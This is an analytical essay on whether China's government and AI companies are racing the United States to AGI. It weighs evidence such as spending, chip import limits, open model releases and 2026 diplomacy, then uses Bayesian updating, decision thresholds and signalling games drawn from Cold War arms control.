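Tang's wish to lead the world openly expresses rivalry, as does the DeepSeek researcher's remark, quoted earlier, that he had no choice but to join an arms race. It is harder to say how much American competition speeds up their companies, because Wu's economic argument for AGI would apply to Alibaba even without it. Chinese developers also have a follower's reasons to hurry. Engineers at Chinese laboratories told Mint that they were still months or more behind, and some considered an existential threat remote. A follower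 below the danger level develops at full speed whether it intends to pace or to race, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on computing over three years, or about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon alone had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. By early 2026 the four largest American cloud companies had announced AI spending of $650 billion for the year, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. That averages about $160 billion each, roughly nine times Alibaba's annual figure. Chinese start-ups also had much less money than American ones. Zhipu had raised $341 million from Alibaba and Tencent, while Microsoft had put about $14 billion into OpenAI.

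This gap is good evidence that Chinese companies will struggle to reach AGI first, but weaker evidence about whether they are trying, because a company's spending depends on its resources as well as its goals. Alibaba's spending plan was enormous for a company of its means, exceeding all its capital spending from 2015 to 2024 combined.

Investors' reluctance is more revealing, because on the whole they did not behave as if they expected AGI soon. Liang complained that Chinese venture capitalists wanted quick profits, and the state-owned Bank of China spread its promised 1 trillion yuan over five years and a wide range of industries, including robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

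The companies' aims are evidence about the government's only if the government shares or directs them. Liang, DeepSeek's founder, met Xi and the premier, Li Qiang, in early 2025, but the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate points out that makers of hardware and cars got the best seats at the meeting with Xi. Charles Sun of Yale, writing in DigiChina, says that the state makes some choices cheaper for firms rather than telling them to build particular models. His examples include a proposed 20% advantage for domestic products in government purchasing and subsidies that reportedly halve electricity costs for some data centres using Chinese chips. On this account, Liang wants AGI for his own reasons, and the government encourages him to run his models on Chinese chips.

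### Other races

Brookings offers a third view, that Chinese companies are racing mainly to make AI more efficient, get more people to use it and build it into physical products. To save computing power, they have developed models that use only part of their network for each task, and others that store numbers less precisely. They give many models away to attract developers, and downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face have overtaken those of American ones. The companies are also quick to put AI into phones, cars and robots.

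This describes the companies' conduct well, but each activity could also help a company that wanted AGI. Efficient models make better use of scarce chips, and widely used products bring in money for research. Brookings also mentions that several American developers have accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. A company that depended on such copying would be following the leaders closely, regardless of what it said about overtaking them.

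Some Chinese experts think the contest that matters is diffusion. Ma (2026) reported in the Global Times that Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described AI competition as a marathon with a blurred finish line. Wu thinks the winner will be the country that gets AI into wide use most efficiently, not the one that makes a particular breakthrough. Someone with this view could want very much to beat the United States and still have little interest in AGI.

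Military AI is probably the clearest case of rivalry with the United States. In the Tsinghua collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University writes that neither country is willing to give way and that each sees the other's deployments as pressure to invest. He notes that China has repeatedly said it won't take part in an AI arms race, but thinks that in practice neither side will let itself look weak. In April 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called military AI a key front in the rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). If Qi is right, China's pace in military AI does depend on that of the United States. But drones and faster targeting do not require AGI, so this is evidence of a race in military AI rather than a race to AGI.

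### How a shortage can look like a choice

American export controls make this evidence harder to interpret. A company that can't buy enough chips for the largest training runs will focus on efficiency and applications, but so will one that doesn't want to do such runs. Lu presents China's reliance on applications as a rational response to its circumstances, while Brookings attributes it partly to necessity.

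The two characters in ChinaTalk's debate disagree about whether a shortage of chips explains China's lack of giant clusters. The believer says Chinese companies would build them if they had the chips. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but spread them over many small sites that often stood partly idle. He thinks China hasn't built giant clusters because it lacks the belief that AGI is close.

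Schaefer's account of local data centres suggests that the chips may be scattered because provinces bought them to meet their own targets with little coordination, not because the central government decided against a giant cluster. That would weaken the sceptic's argument, although a leadership that urgently wanted AGI would presumably have stepped in sooner.

A better test is what happens when the shortage eases. The United States relaxed its controls to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's newest. Brookings reports that the Chinese government then limited H200 imports to protect domestic chipmakers. So if Chinese companies bought few H200s, American controls were not the only reason.

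A government that expected AGI within a few years and badly wanted to be first should have let in every chip it could get. One that expected a longer contest might limit imports, accepting slower progress now to build a chip industry that Washington could not cut off. A government that cared only about industrial self-reliance would also limit imports.

| What the government wants | Probability before | Chance that it would limit imports | Probability after |
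|---|---|---|---|
| To be first to AGI within a few years | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| To be first to AGI over a longer period | 30% | 50% | 32% |
| Self-reliance and diffusion, whoever reaches AGI first | 50% | 60% | 64% |

The H200 decision lowers the probability of an urgent race by almost four-fifths but barely changes the probability of a long one. It is therefore useful evidence of when China's leadership expects AGI, but provides little evidence of whether the leadership wants AGI.

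The decision also doesn't show what the companies wanted, which may have been more chips than the government let them buy. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. American officials evidently thought those firms were looking for computing power abroad.

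### Open models, travel limits and chip factories

Chinese developers release many of their best models for anyone to download and modify. A company that thought it was about to reach AGI first would probably keep its methods secret. A company that is behind gains users and outside help by publishing, and gives away less because the leaders already have something better. A company interested mainly in getting AI widely used would publish too. Sun argues that when computing power is scarce, giving models away and competing on efficiency makes commercial sense.

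Open release is therefore mild evidence that a company does not expect to win soon, but almost no evidence about whether it wants to win. A company's decision to stop releasing its models as it caught up with the Americans would be more informative. Chorzempa notes that nothing in the Five-Year Plan prevents a company such as Alibaba from doing so. But a company might also stop because it had found that customers would pay.

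A government that limits its researchers' foreign travel may be secretly racing and want to keep their knowledge at home, but it may also fear spies or worry that foreign companies will recruit its scientists. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), Chen complains that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect trade secrets and sensitive data. A security ministry with such worries would favour travel limits even if nobody in the government had thought about AGI. Limits that applied only to people working on the most advanced models, and that tightened after an American breakthrough, would be better evidence of a race.

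China's investment in domestic chips is weak evidence that it is racing to AGI, because it fits almost every other explanation too. A country racing to AGI needs a reliable supply of chips, but a domestic supply is also useful for making weapons, phones and cars, and it protects the economy against sanctions. China set up its first big semiconductor fund in 2014, years before ChatGPT or the American controls of 2022, so it would probably have invested heavily in any case. The fund's third round, of $47 billion, shows that the leadership cares a great deal about chips, but it doesn't show whether AGI is the reason.

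How the government distributes the chips would be more revealing. Alibaba's cloud business has used its own chips to build clusters that serve more than 400 customers, which looks like diffusion. If the government instead reserved most of the country's best chips for one or two frontier developers, that would be much harder to explain unless its goal was AGI.

### Speeches and diplomacy in late 2026

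At a national AI conference in July 2026, Xi said AI must always remain under human control. He also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security in AI and put their own security above that of others, which Mint's reporters took as a criticism of the American chip controls. A country that is behind in AI has good reason to call for restraint and open trade whatever it intends, because both would help it catch up.

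Chen published a long article on AI on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing. In Cowhig's translation, Chen describes AI as "the main arena of global technological competition" and calls for a nationwide mobilisation of resources. Both remarks could support the claim that China is racing, but his instruction in the same passage to "emphasize an application-oriented approach" could count against it.

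Chen's article is better evidence of what his ministry fears than of how fast the leadership wants to develop AI. Most of it concerns threats such as political rumours, hacking and espionage, which a security minister is responsible for countering. Mint treated the article as part of a Chinese defence of rapid development, but Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report, points out that Chen did not mention the American calls to slow down, and it found no sign that the timing was coordinated.

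On 14 September, China's foreign ministry spokesman described the American calls to slow down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hold back a rival. This response is weak evidence that China is racing, because Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger, and had asked the United States to keep its chip controls. Almost any Chinese government would have rejected that package, whether or not it was racing. China's reply to a proposal that demanded about as much of both countries would be far more informative.

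After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that their teams discussed the subject again just before Xi visited Washington in September. At that summit, the two leaders agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for urgent warnings about AI incidents.

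The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The new name is no more reliable a guide to China's aims than a loose translation of 通用人工智能, though people could mistake it for an admission that China is pursuing superintelligence. Trump and his officials use the term for AI in general, and the Chinese state news agency, Xinhua, was still writing about "artificial intelligence" in November.

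Progress after September was modest. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had established the dialogue and that he expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials still had to settle the details of the warning channel when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

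Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included that commitment. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. In Shenzhen, Xi again called for cooperation on safety, while Trump rejected what he called "globalist regulation". Trump's administration had announced the new rules on chips in foreign data centres three days before the meeting.

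None of this diplomacy is strong evidence for or against a race. Rivals have reason to prevent accidents even while they compete. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, set up their hotline in 1963, during an arms race. Sharing test methods would be a little more informative, because it might reveal something about each side's models. If the Chinese government delayed an important model because of what it learned in the talks, that would be real evidence of restraint.

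### Where the two sides part

Those who think China is racing to AGI and those who doubt it agree on several points. Both accept that AI is a top priority for the Chinese leadership, that DeepSeek, Zhipu and some other companies want to build AGI, that China is trying to depend less on American technology, and that American companies spend much more than Chinese ones. Few sceptics would deny that China competes with the United States in AI.

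Analysts disagree mostly about the central leadership. Jamestown thinks that Xi already regards AGI as attainable and treats the diffusion of AI as a step towards it. ChinaTalk found no clear evidence in early 2025 that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. Later evidence supports the sceptics on timing, because the Five-Year Plan gives AGI only a small place and the government turned away chips that an urgent race would have needed. It is weaker evidence that the leadership isn't aiming for AGI at all, since leaders who wanted to reach it in fifteen years on Chinese chips might have done almost everything that China's leaders have done so far.

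China's AI companies are closer to racing than its government is. Several want to build AGI, some of their leaders talk about beating the Americans, and Zhipu has begun a two-year effort to build AI that improves itself. Whether they win over senior officials could matter more than anything in the government's current plans. In early 2025 the investor Allen Zhu, who a year earlier had called believers in AGI delusional, said that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. If senior officials changed their minds in the same way, China could turn its existing researchers, companies and system for directing national resources towards AGI, and judgements based on its earlier restraint would quickly become unreliable.

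## From evidence to a probability and a decision

After weighing each speech, plan and budget separately, an analyst has to combine them into a probability that the developer or state is racing. A government deciding whether to tighten chip controls or join a pause needs that probability, and it needs to know how high the probability must be to justify acting. The hard part of applying Bayes' rule here is choosing the numbers honestly. Working in a fixed order helps, because an analyst who has already settled the early steps can't adjust them later to get a preferred answer.

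### The hypothesis and the prior

"China is racing" is too vague to have a probability. A usable hypothesis names the actor, the goal, the timescale and the date, as in "On 1 December 2026, China's central government is *sprinting* to AGI." Sprinting means racing, in the strict sense, to reach AGI ahead of the United States within about five years. Efforts by DeepSeek or the provinces would not count, nor would a leadership that hopes to reach AGI in fifteen years on Chinese chips. The precise wording also makes it harder to shift to defending an easier claim, such as that China wants to lead the world in AI.

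The next step is to choose a prior, which is best based on how often similar governments have done similar things. Great powers have sometimes rushed to be first, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, but governments call many technologies strategic without starting such a programme. For a country with a powerful rival and a technology it considers vital, 20% is a reasonable prior. Nobody has a good count of such cases, so another analyst could defend 10% or 40%.

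The prior must not draw on evidence that the analyst will count later. Someone who starts at 50% because Xi Jinping describes AI in his speeches as a contest between countries, and then raises the estimate because of those speeches, has counted them twice.

### Two readings of the same evidence

The analyst then gives each item of evidence a likelihood ratio, and should write down both probabilities behind it. The table shows the ratios chosen by a sceptical analyst and a worried one, who both start from a probability of 20%. All the numbers are illustrative.

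| Evidence | Sceptical analyst | Worried analyst | Worried ratio divided by sceptical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rhetoric about AGI | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Plans for diffusion | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.50 |
| No visible central project | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.60 |
| Few imports of advanced chips | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Chinese companies scaling up | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| All five multiplied together | 0.47 | 2.70 | 5.77 |
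| Probability of a sprint | 10% | 40% | |

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The sceptic multiplies 0.25 by 0.468 and gets odds of 0.117, or a probability of about 10%. The worried analyst multiplies 0.25 by 2.7 and gets odds of 0.675, or a probability of about 40%.

No item raises one analyst's estimate and lowers the other's, although the worried analyst thinks the chip imports aren't evidence either way. Their estimates differ by a factor of four only because they disagree about how strong the evidence is. Most of the gap comes from the rhetoric, the diffusion plans and the missing project. If the sceptic accepted the worried analyst's ratios for those three items alone, his estimate would rise from 10% to 32%. If he accepted the ratios for the other two items instead, it would rise only to 14%.

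This shows the analysts where more research would help. A translator could check a sample of official documents to see how often 通用人工智能 means AGI and how often it means general-purpose AI, which would narrow the disagreement about rhetoric. By the rule for empty searches, a ratio of 0.5 for the missing project implies that outsiders would notice half of such projects, and a ratio of 0.8 implies they would notice a fifth. The analysts could compare those figures with how quickly outsiders found large projects whose history is now public.

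### Evidence that shares a cause

Multiplying ratios is only correct if each one allows for the evidence already counted. If $E_1$ is the first item and $E_2$ the second, the ratio for $E_2$ is

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1,\ \text{sprinting})}{P(E_2 \mid E_1,\ \text{not sprinting})}$$

Suppose the sceptic's ratio of 0.6 for diffusion plans came from the AI Plus strategy. The new Five-Year Plan also emphasises adoption, but it adds little evidence, because the same leadership was behind both documents and was almost bound to repeat the theme after issuing AI Plus. If 90% of sprinting governments and 95% of others would have done so, the Plan's ratio is about 0.95, and the sceptic's estimate stays at about 10%. Counting the Plan as another 0.6 would wrongly lower the estimate to about 7%.

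The same mistake can make a race look more likely. A worried analyst who counted two of Xi's speeches separately, giving each a likelihood ratio of 2.5, would go from 40% after the first speech to 63% after the second. If Xi had merely repeated himself, the estimate should have stayed at 40%.

Even the five items in the table may overlap, in which case double counting has pushed both analysts too far from their shared starting point, in opposite directions. Leaders who thought AGI was distant would probably write diffusion plans, start no central project and feel little need for foreign chips. The sceptic's ratios for these three items multiply to 0.24. If the sceptic treated them as signs of one belief and gave them a combined ratio of 0.4, the sceptic's estimate would rise to 16%. Similarly, excitement over DeepSeek's success may have encouraged both the official rhetoric and the companies'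 expansion. If the worried analyst gave that pair a combined ratio of 2.5 instead of 3.75, that analyst's estimate would fall to 31%.

To check whether two items of evidence overlap, an analyst can imagine already knowing whether the government is sprinting. If learning about one item would still make the other more likely, the two items need a joint likelihood ratio.

### Varying the numbers

An estimate of 10% or 40% looks more exact than it is, so the analyst should check how much it changes with different inputs. With a prior of 10%, the sceptic would end up at 5% and the worried analyst at 23%; with a prior of 40%, they would end up at 24% and 64%.

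How the analyst describes an item can matter even more. "Few imports of advanced chips" is weak evidence against a sprint, because American controls could explain it. "The government turned away chips that it could have had", as Beijing reportedly did with Nvidia's H200, is much stronger evidence. If 10% of sprinting governments and 56% of others would do that, the ratio is 0.18, which would lower the sceptic's probability of a sprint to 2.5% and the worried analyst's to 11%. Chip imports explain little of the disagreement in the table, but establishing firmly who limited them could do more to resolve it than anything else on the list.

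The list may also be incomplete, since it leaves out the Chinese government's pressure on companies to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Including that pressure at a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise the estimates to 15% and 50%. A hypothesis with several parts needs evidence for each part, and this is the only one of these items that gives much evidence about whether China's pace depends on America's. The five in the table mostly concern what Chinese leaders want and how soon they expect to get it.

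The last step is to write down, with the date, what would change the result and by how much. Suppose both analysts agree now that a decision to reserve most of China's best chips for one or two developers would have a ratio of 5. If that decision were made, their estimates would become 37% and 77%. Having agreed to the ratio in advance, the sceptic would find it harder to explain the decision away. The worried analyst would likewise find it harder to dismiss evidence of restraint, which some Cold War officials rejected however much of it they saw.

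### How probable a race must be before acting

Suppose a government can either respond as to a race, by speeding up its own development and refusing joint pauses, or hold back. Let $F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a missed race. Each is the extra harm done by the wrong choice compared with the right one. If the probability of a race is $p$, responding has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$ and holding back has an expected cost of $pM$. Responding is better when

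$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a false alarm does 3 units of harm and a missed race does 7, the threshold for responding is a 30% probability of a race. The sceptic puts the probability at 10%, so the expected harm is 2.7 from responding and 0.7 from holding back. The worried analyst puts it at 40%, which makes the expected harm 1.8 from responding and 2.8 from holding back. The analyst should therefore respond and the sceptic should hold back, even though they agree about the harms and the rule.

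The probability threshold for preparing can be well below 50%, so a government may sensibly prepare for a race it thinks is unlikely. General Groves's caution about a German atomic bomb makes sense by this reasoning. But preparing for a race doesn't justify telling the public that one is under way.

People disagree about the harms as much as about the probabilities. Those who think a state should hurry to build AGI before its competitors believe a missed race would be ruinous, because whoever controls AGI first could dominate everybody else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this, because a small lead might not be enough for domination, and a state that was behind could steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. If they are right, and the harm from a missed race is 3 instead of 7, the threshold rises to 50%.

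They also argue that a race would be more dangerous than its supporters admit and that cooperation would be worth more. They use payoffs to show how these arguments change a state's choice.

| What happens | Payoff according to supporters of racing | Payoff according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 5 |
| The state races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
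| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| The state holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

On the supporters' payoffs, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it does not need to estimate its rival's intentions. On the revised payoffs, a false alarm lowers the state's payoff from 5 to 3, and a missed race lowers it from 1 to 0. The threshold is then two-thirds, and neither analyst should favour racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that their argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so the exact threshold is just an example.

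A government also has more than two options, and each has its own threshold. Extra monitoring might cause a loss of 0.1 if there were no race and prevent a loss of 2 if there were, which gives a threshold of about 5%, so both analysts should support it. An attack on a rival's data centre is at the other extreme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal for states to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage and, as a last resort, missile strikes. They worry that a state might fire on a site because it wrongly believed its rival was training an advanced system there. If that mistake were 19 times as bad as failing to strike when it was necessary, the threshold would be 95%. The analysts' estimates of 10% and 40% lead to different decisions only for responses whose thresholds fall between them.

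### How a response can create the race it assumed

The rule so far treats the rival's conduct as fixed, but the rival will react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races may convince its rival that racing is the only way to stay safe. The rival may also wrongly conclude that mutual restraint was never possible. A state that races because it expects its rival to race can therefore cause the rival to do so.

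Suppose there is a 30% chance that a rival that isn't racing will start if a government responds as if it were. If the government responds when the probability that the rival is racing is only 10%, it raises that probability to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. Officials who later see the rival racing might take it as proof that they were right. To guard against this, they should record their estimate before acting and check whether the rival sped up before or after the government responded.

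The risk of provoking a race also makes a false alarm more harmful. If a provoked race would add 10 to the harm, the expected harm from a false alarm rises from 3 to 3 + 0.3 × 10, or 6. With the harm from a missed race still at 7, the threshold rises to 46%, so the worried analyst, whose estimate is 40%, should now hold back.

Nobody has measured how likely China would be to react in this way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence but may feel forced to if the belief that there is a race becomes widespread. China's push to match Mythos shows that American advances can change Chinese priorities, though China was responding to a company's advance, not to the American government declaring a race.

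The argument doesn't apply to a rival that would race whatever anyone else did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on how to treat a rival that is certain to race, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. But a state doesn't need certainty to have good reason to respond. On their revised payoffs, a probability above two-thirds that the rival will race would be enough.

### The case against waiting

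Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should try hard to stay ahead, partly for the sake of safety. He thought a healthy lead would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage to make its systems safe, and negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. If he is right, a government that held back until it was sure of its rival's intentions might lose the lead it would later need.

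In the example, suppose waiting doubles the harm from a missed race from 7 to 14. With the harm from a false alarm at 6, the threshold falls back to 30%, and the worried analyst should respond after all. The decision therefore depends on whether responding is more likely to provoke a race than waiting is to lose one, and reasonable people can disagree about how likely each is.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* questions several of Aschenbrenner's assumptions. He seems to expect that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it, and that Beijing would then either accept American terms or lose a conflict in which the United States suffered acceptable losses. He also expects the American government to spend its lead on safety, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in safety. These are good objections to racing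 as a plan, but weaker evidence that waiting has few downsides.

A government can limit what it would lose by waiting, without joining a race. For instance, better protection against theft helps preserve a lead whether or not the rival is racing, and it gives the rival little reason to hurry.

### Making an offer that a racer would refuse

A government can also use the time to learn more, by making an offer that a sprinting government would probably refuse and one that isn't sprinting would probably accept. For example, the United States might propose that both countries keep their largest training runs below an agreed size for six months and let inspectors into their biggest data centres.

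Suppose that 60% of governments that are not sprinting would accept the offer, as would 15% of those that are. The likelihood ratio is then 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, for acceptance and 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1, for refusal. The worried analyst's probability of a sprint would move from 40% to 14% after an acceptance, or to 59% after a refusal. With the original threshold of 30%, the reply would determine the analyst's decision. The analyst's expected loss would fall from 1.8 to 1.14, so the offer is worth making if the offer and the delay together add a loss of less than 0.66. The sceptic's probability would move from 10% to about 3% or about 20%. Neither result would change the sceptic's decision, so the sceptic gains nothing from the test.

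The offer has to require about as much of one side as of the other, because otherwise even a government that was not sprinting would refuse it. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 did not meet this condition.

### How large the first step should be

An offer can also be too small to be informative or too large to be acceptable. Kydd (2000), a political scientist, showed that two trustworthy rivals can reassure each other if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. His book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) develops the idea in a two-round game, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested on real people in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

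In each round, both sides choose whether to cooperate or defect. After the first round, each sees what the other did. A benign side would rather cooperate with a cooperative rival than exploit it, and a hostile side has the opposite preference. Each side knows its own type but not the other's.

| Outcome | Payoff to a benign side | Payoff to a hostile side |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
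| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

These are the payoffs in the second round. In the first, a number $\alpha$ multiplies them, so a small $\alpha$ means a minor deal. Let $t$ be each side's trust, meaning the probability it gives that the other is benign. Suppose that benign sides cooperate in the first round, hostile sides defect, and a benign side cooperates again only if both cooperated before. A benign side is then willing to take the risk if

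$$t(2\alpha+2)-(1-t)\alpha > t\alpha$$

The left side is what it expects from cooperating. The right side is what it expects from defecting, which gains it something in the first round but ruins the second. A hostile side prefers to defect at once, instead of pretending to be benign, if

$$2t\alpha > t(\alpha+2)-(1-t)\alpha$$

When $t$ is below one half, the two conditions together simplify to

$$2t < \alpha < \frac{2t}{1-2t}$$

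If trust is 20%, the first deal must matter between 0.4 and 0.67 times as much as the main one. If it mattered only 0.2 times as much, a hostile side would cooperate, hoping to exploit its rival later, and if it mattered just as much, even a benign side would refuse for fear of exploitation. If trust is only 10%, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.25. The range never disappears, so Kydd concludes that benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other.

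In this model, a government can race without being hostile. If it hurries only because it fears its rival, it counts as benign and might well accept a joint slowdown.

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, play the game for money. The program paired players at random, made each one benign or hostile, and told them the chance that their partner was benign. The results supported Kydd's main idea, since benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round were benign, compared with nearly 85% at the highest. If about half of players were benign, cooperating in the first round had a likelihood ratio for hostility of roughly 0.7 at the lowest stakes and 0.2 at the highest.

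But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicts. When players were told there was a one-in-three chance that their partner was benign, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even at moderate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, and governments may behave differently. But if officials are equally wary, a refusal is weaker evidence of hostility than the theory implies. In the example of the training limit, suppose that only 30% of non-sprinting governments would accept, instead of 60%. A refusal would then raise the worried analyst's probability of a sprint only from 40% to 45%.

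### Small reciprocal steps

When a single large offer seems too risky, a government can take several small steps and watch the response. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed this in 1962 as a way to reverse the arms race, and called it GRIT (graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction). One side would begin with a modest concession and invite the other to follow. It would then match the risk of each further step to how much the other side had reciprocated, and vary the kinds of step.

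Each reply is a new piece of evidence. If a rival reciprocated four times, and each reply independently had a likelihood ratio of 0.7, the worried analyst's 40% would fall to 14%. Osgood's advice to vary the steps helps keep the replies independent, because four concessions of the same kind might all have one convenient explanation. Patell and Guest add that a state with a record of restraint can more easily convince others to believe its later promises.

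*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* recommends sharing AI safety research, partly as a signal of cooperative intentions. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would make everyone safer, but it is a rather weak signal. The paper itself points out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of their AI, so even a racing state has reason to share. A government would reveal more by delaying one large training run for a month and offering to extend the delay if its rival did the same.

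### What Gorbachev's concessions revealed

The best-known real-world test of such steps is the concessions made by Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader. In December 1987 he and President Reagan signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear weapons (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, *Trust or verification?*). To get the treaty, Gorbachev accepted the American "zero option" as its basis. Snyder counted this among his substantial concessions (*The Gorbachev Revolution*, 1988).

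A year later, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, or 10%, without waiting for an agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev to Cut Troops* (1988) reported that he hoped the United States and the Europeans would "also take certain steps". The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the cuts included 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks in Eastern Europe. He also promised to disband six tank divisions there and to withdraw units that specialised in crossing rivers during an assault.

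An observer should have given some parts of Gorbachev's speech more weight than others. The Center for History and New Media's *CIA National Intelligence Estimate* quotes his declaration that states must no longer use force as an instrument of foreign policy. This was weak evidence, because an aggressive state could have said the same thing. His pledge to give up tanks and river-crossing units was more informative. An army needs them more for invading its neighbours than for defending itself, so an aggressive state would lose more by giving them up than a defensive one would.

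The evidence was still ambiguous. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* argued that Gorbachev might sincerely want an accommodation or might be trying to divide the Western alliance. It also noted that the Soviet economy was struggling, which gave him a reason to save money in either case. The Center for History and New Media's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* points out that even after the cuts, Soviet conventional forces in Europe would be larger than NATO's. Suppose an American official thought there was a 70% chance that Soviet aims were still aggressive, and that 20% of aggressive leaders and 50% of others would have made such an announcement. The official should have lowered the 70% to about 48%, which is a large change but still leaves aggressive aims about as likely as not.

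President-elect George H. W. Bush said he needed time to review the issues. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, judges that his caution lost at least a year of dramatic arms reductions. That judgment is easier to make in hindsight, but it is a fair reminder that a false alarm can do harm even if it never starts a war. Documents that the National Security Archive (2018) published also show senior officials in Italy, a US ally, complaining that defence spending would be harder to maintain if the public felt less threatened. Officials with this concern have a reason to keep their estimate of the threat high.

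The most useful evidence came afterwards. American intelligence could check whether Soviet troops were really leaving. When communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in late 1989, the Soviet army did not intervene. A leader who was only pretending to have given up expansion would have found it very hard to let those governments fall. In his book, Kydd argues that Gorbachev eventually convinced even suspicious Western observers because he did things an expansionist would not have done.

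The case supports costly steps more clearly than it supports Osgood's whole method. RAND's *Gorbachev and GRIT* asks whether arms control succeeded because of the unilateral actions or in spite of them, and one case can't settle that. The weak Soviet economy may also explain many of Gorbachev's concessions at once, so an analyst who multiplied a separate likelihood ratio for each would have become confident too quickly. His conduct also couldn't guarantee a successor's, and Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow him in August 1991.

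### Indicators that a rival knows about

A rival that learns which indicators an observer uses may change its behaviour to look harmless. Suppose that 60% of sprinting governments mention AGI in their published plans, compared with 30% of others, so a mention has a likelihood ratio of 2. If half of the sprinting governments that mention AGI delete the word after learning that foreign analysts count it, the ratio falls to 1, and a mention no longer helps analysts tell sprinting governments from others.

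Some indicators remain useful even after everyone knows about them, because faking them would slow a racing government down. If it scattered its best chips among hospitals and provincial data centres to look as if it only wanted to spread the use of AI, it would have fewer left for training a frontier model. Similarly, if it kept its leading AI researchers on separate industrial projects for appearances, it would get less AGI research done. Programme names and speeches are easier to fake because a government can change them quickly without slowing its research.

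It is often better for an observer to publish the indicators that are hard to fake and keep a few easier ones secret. Keeping them all secret would stop anyone from faking them, but a rival that isn't racing wouldn't know how to reassure the observer. The few secret indicators let the observer check whether the rival behaves the same way when it doesn't know that anyone is looking.
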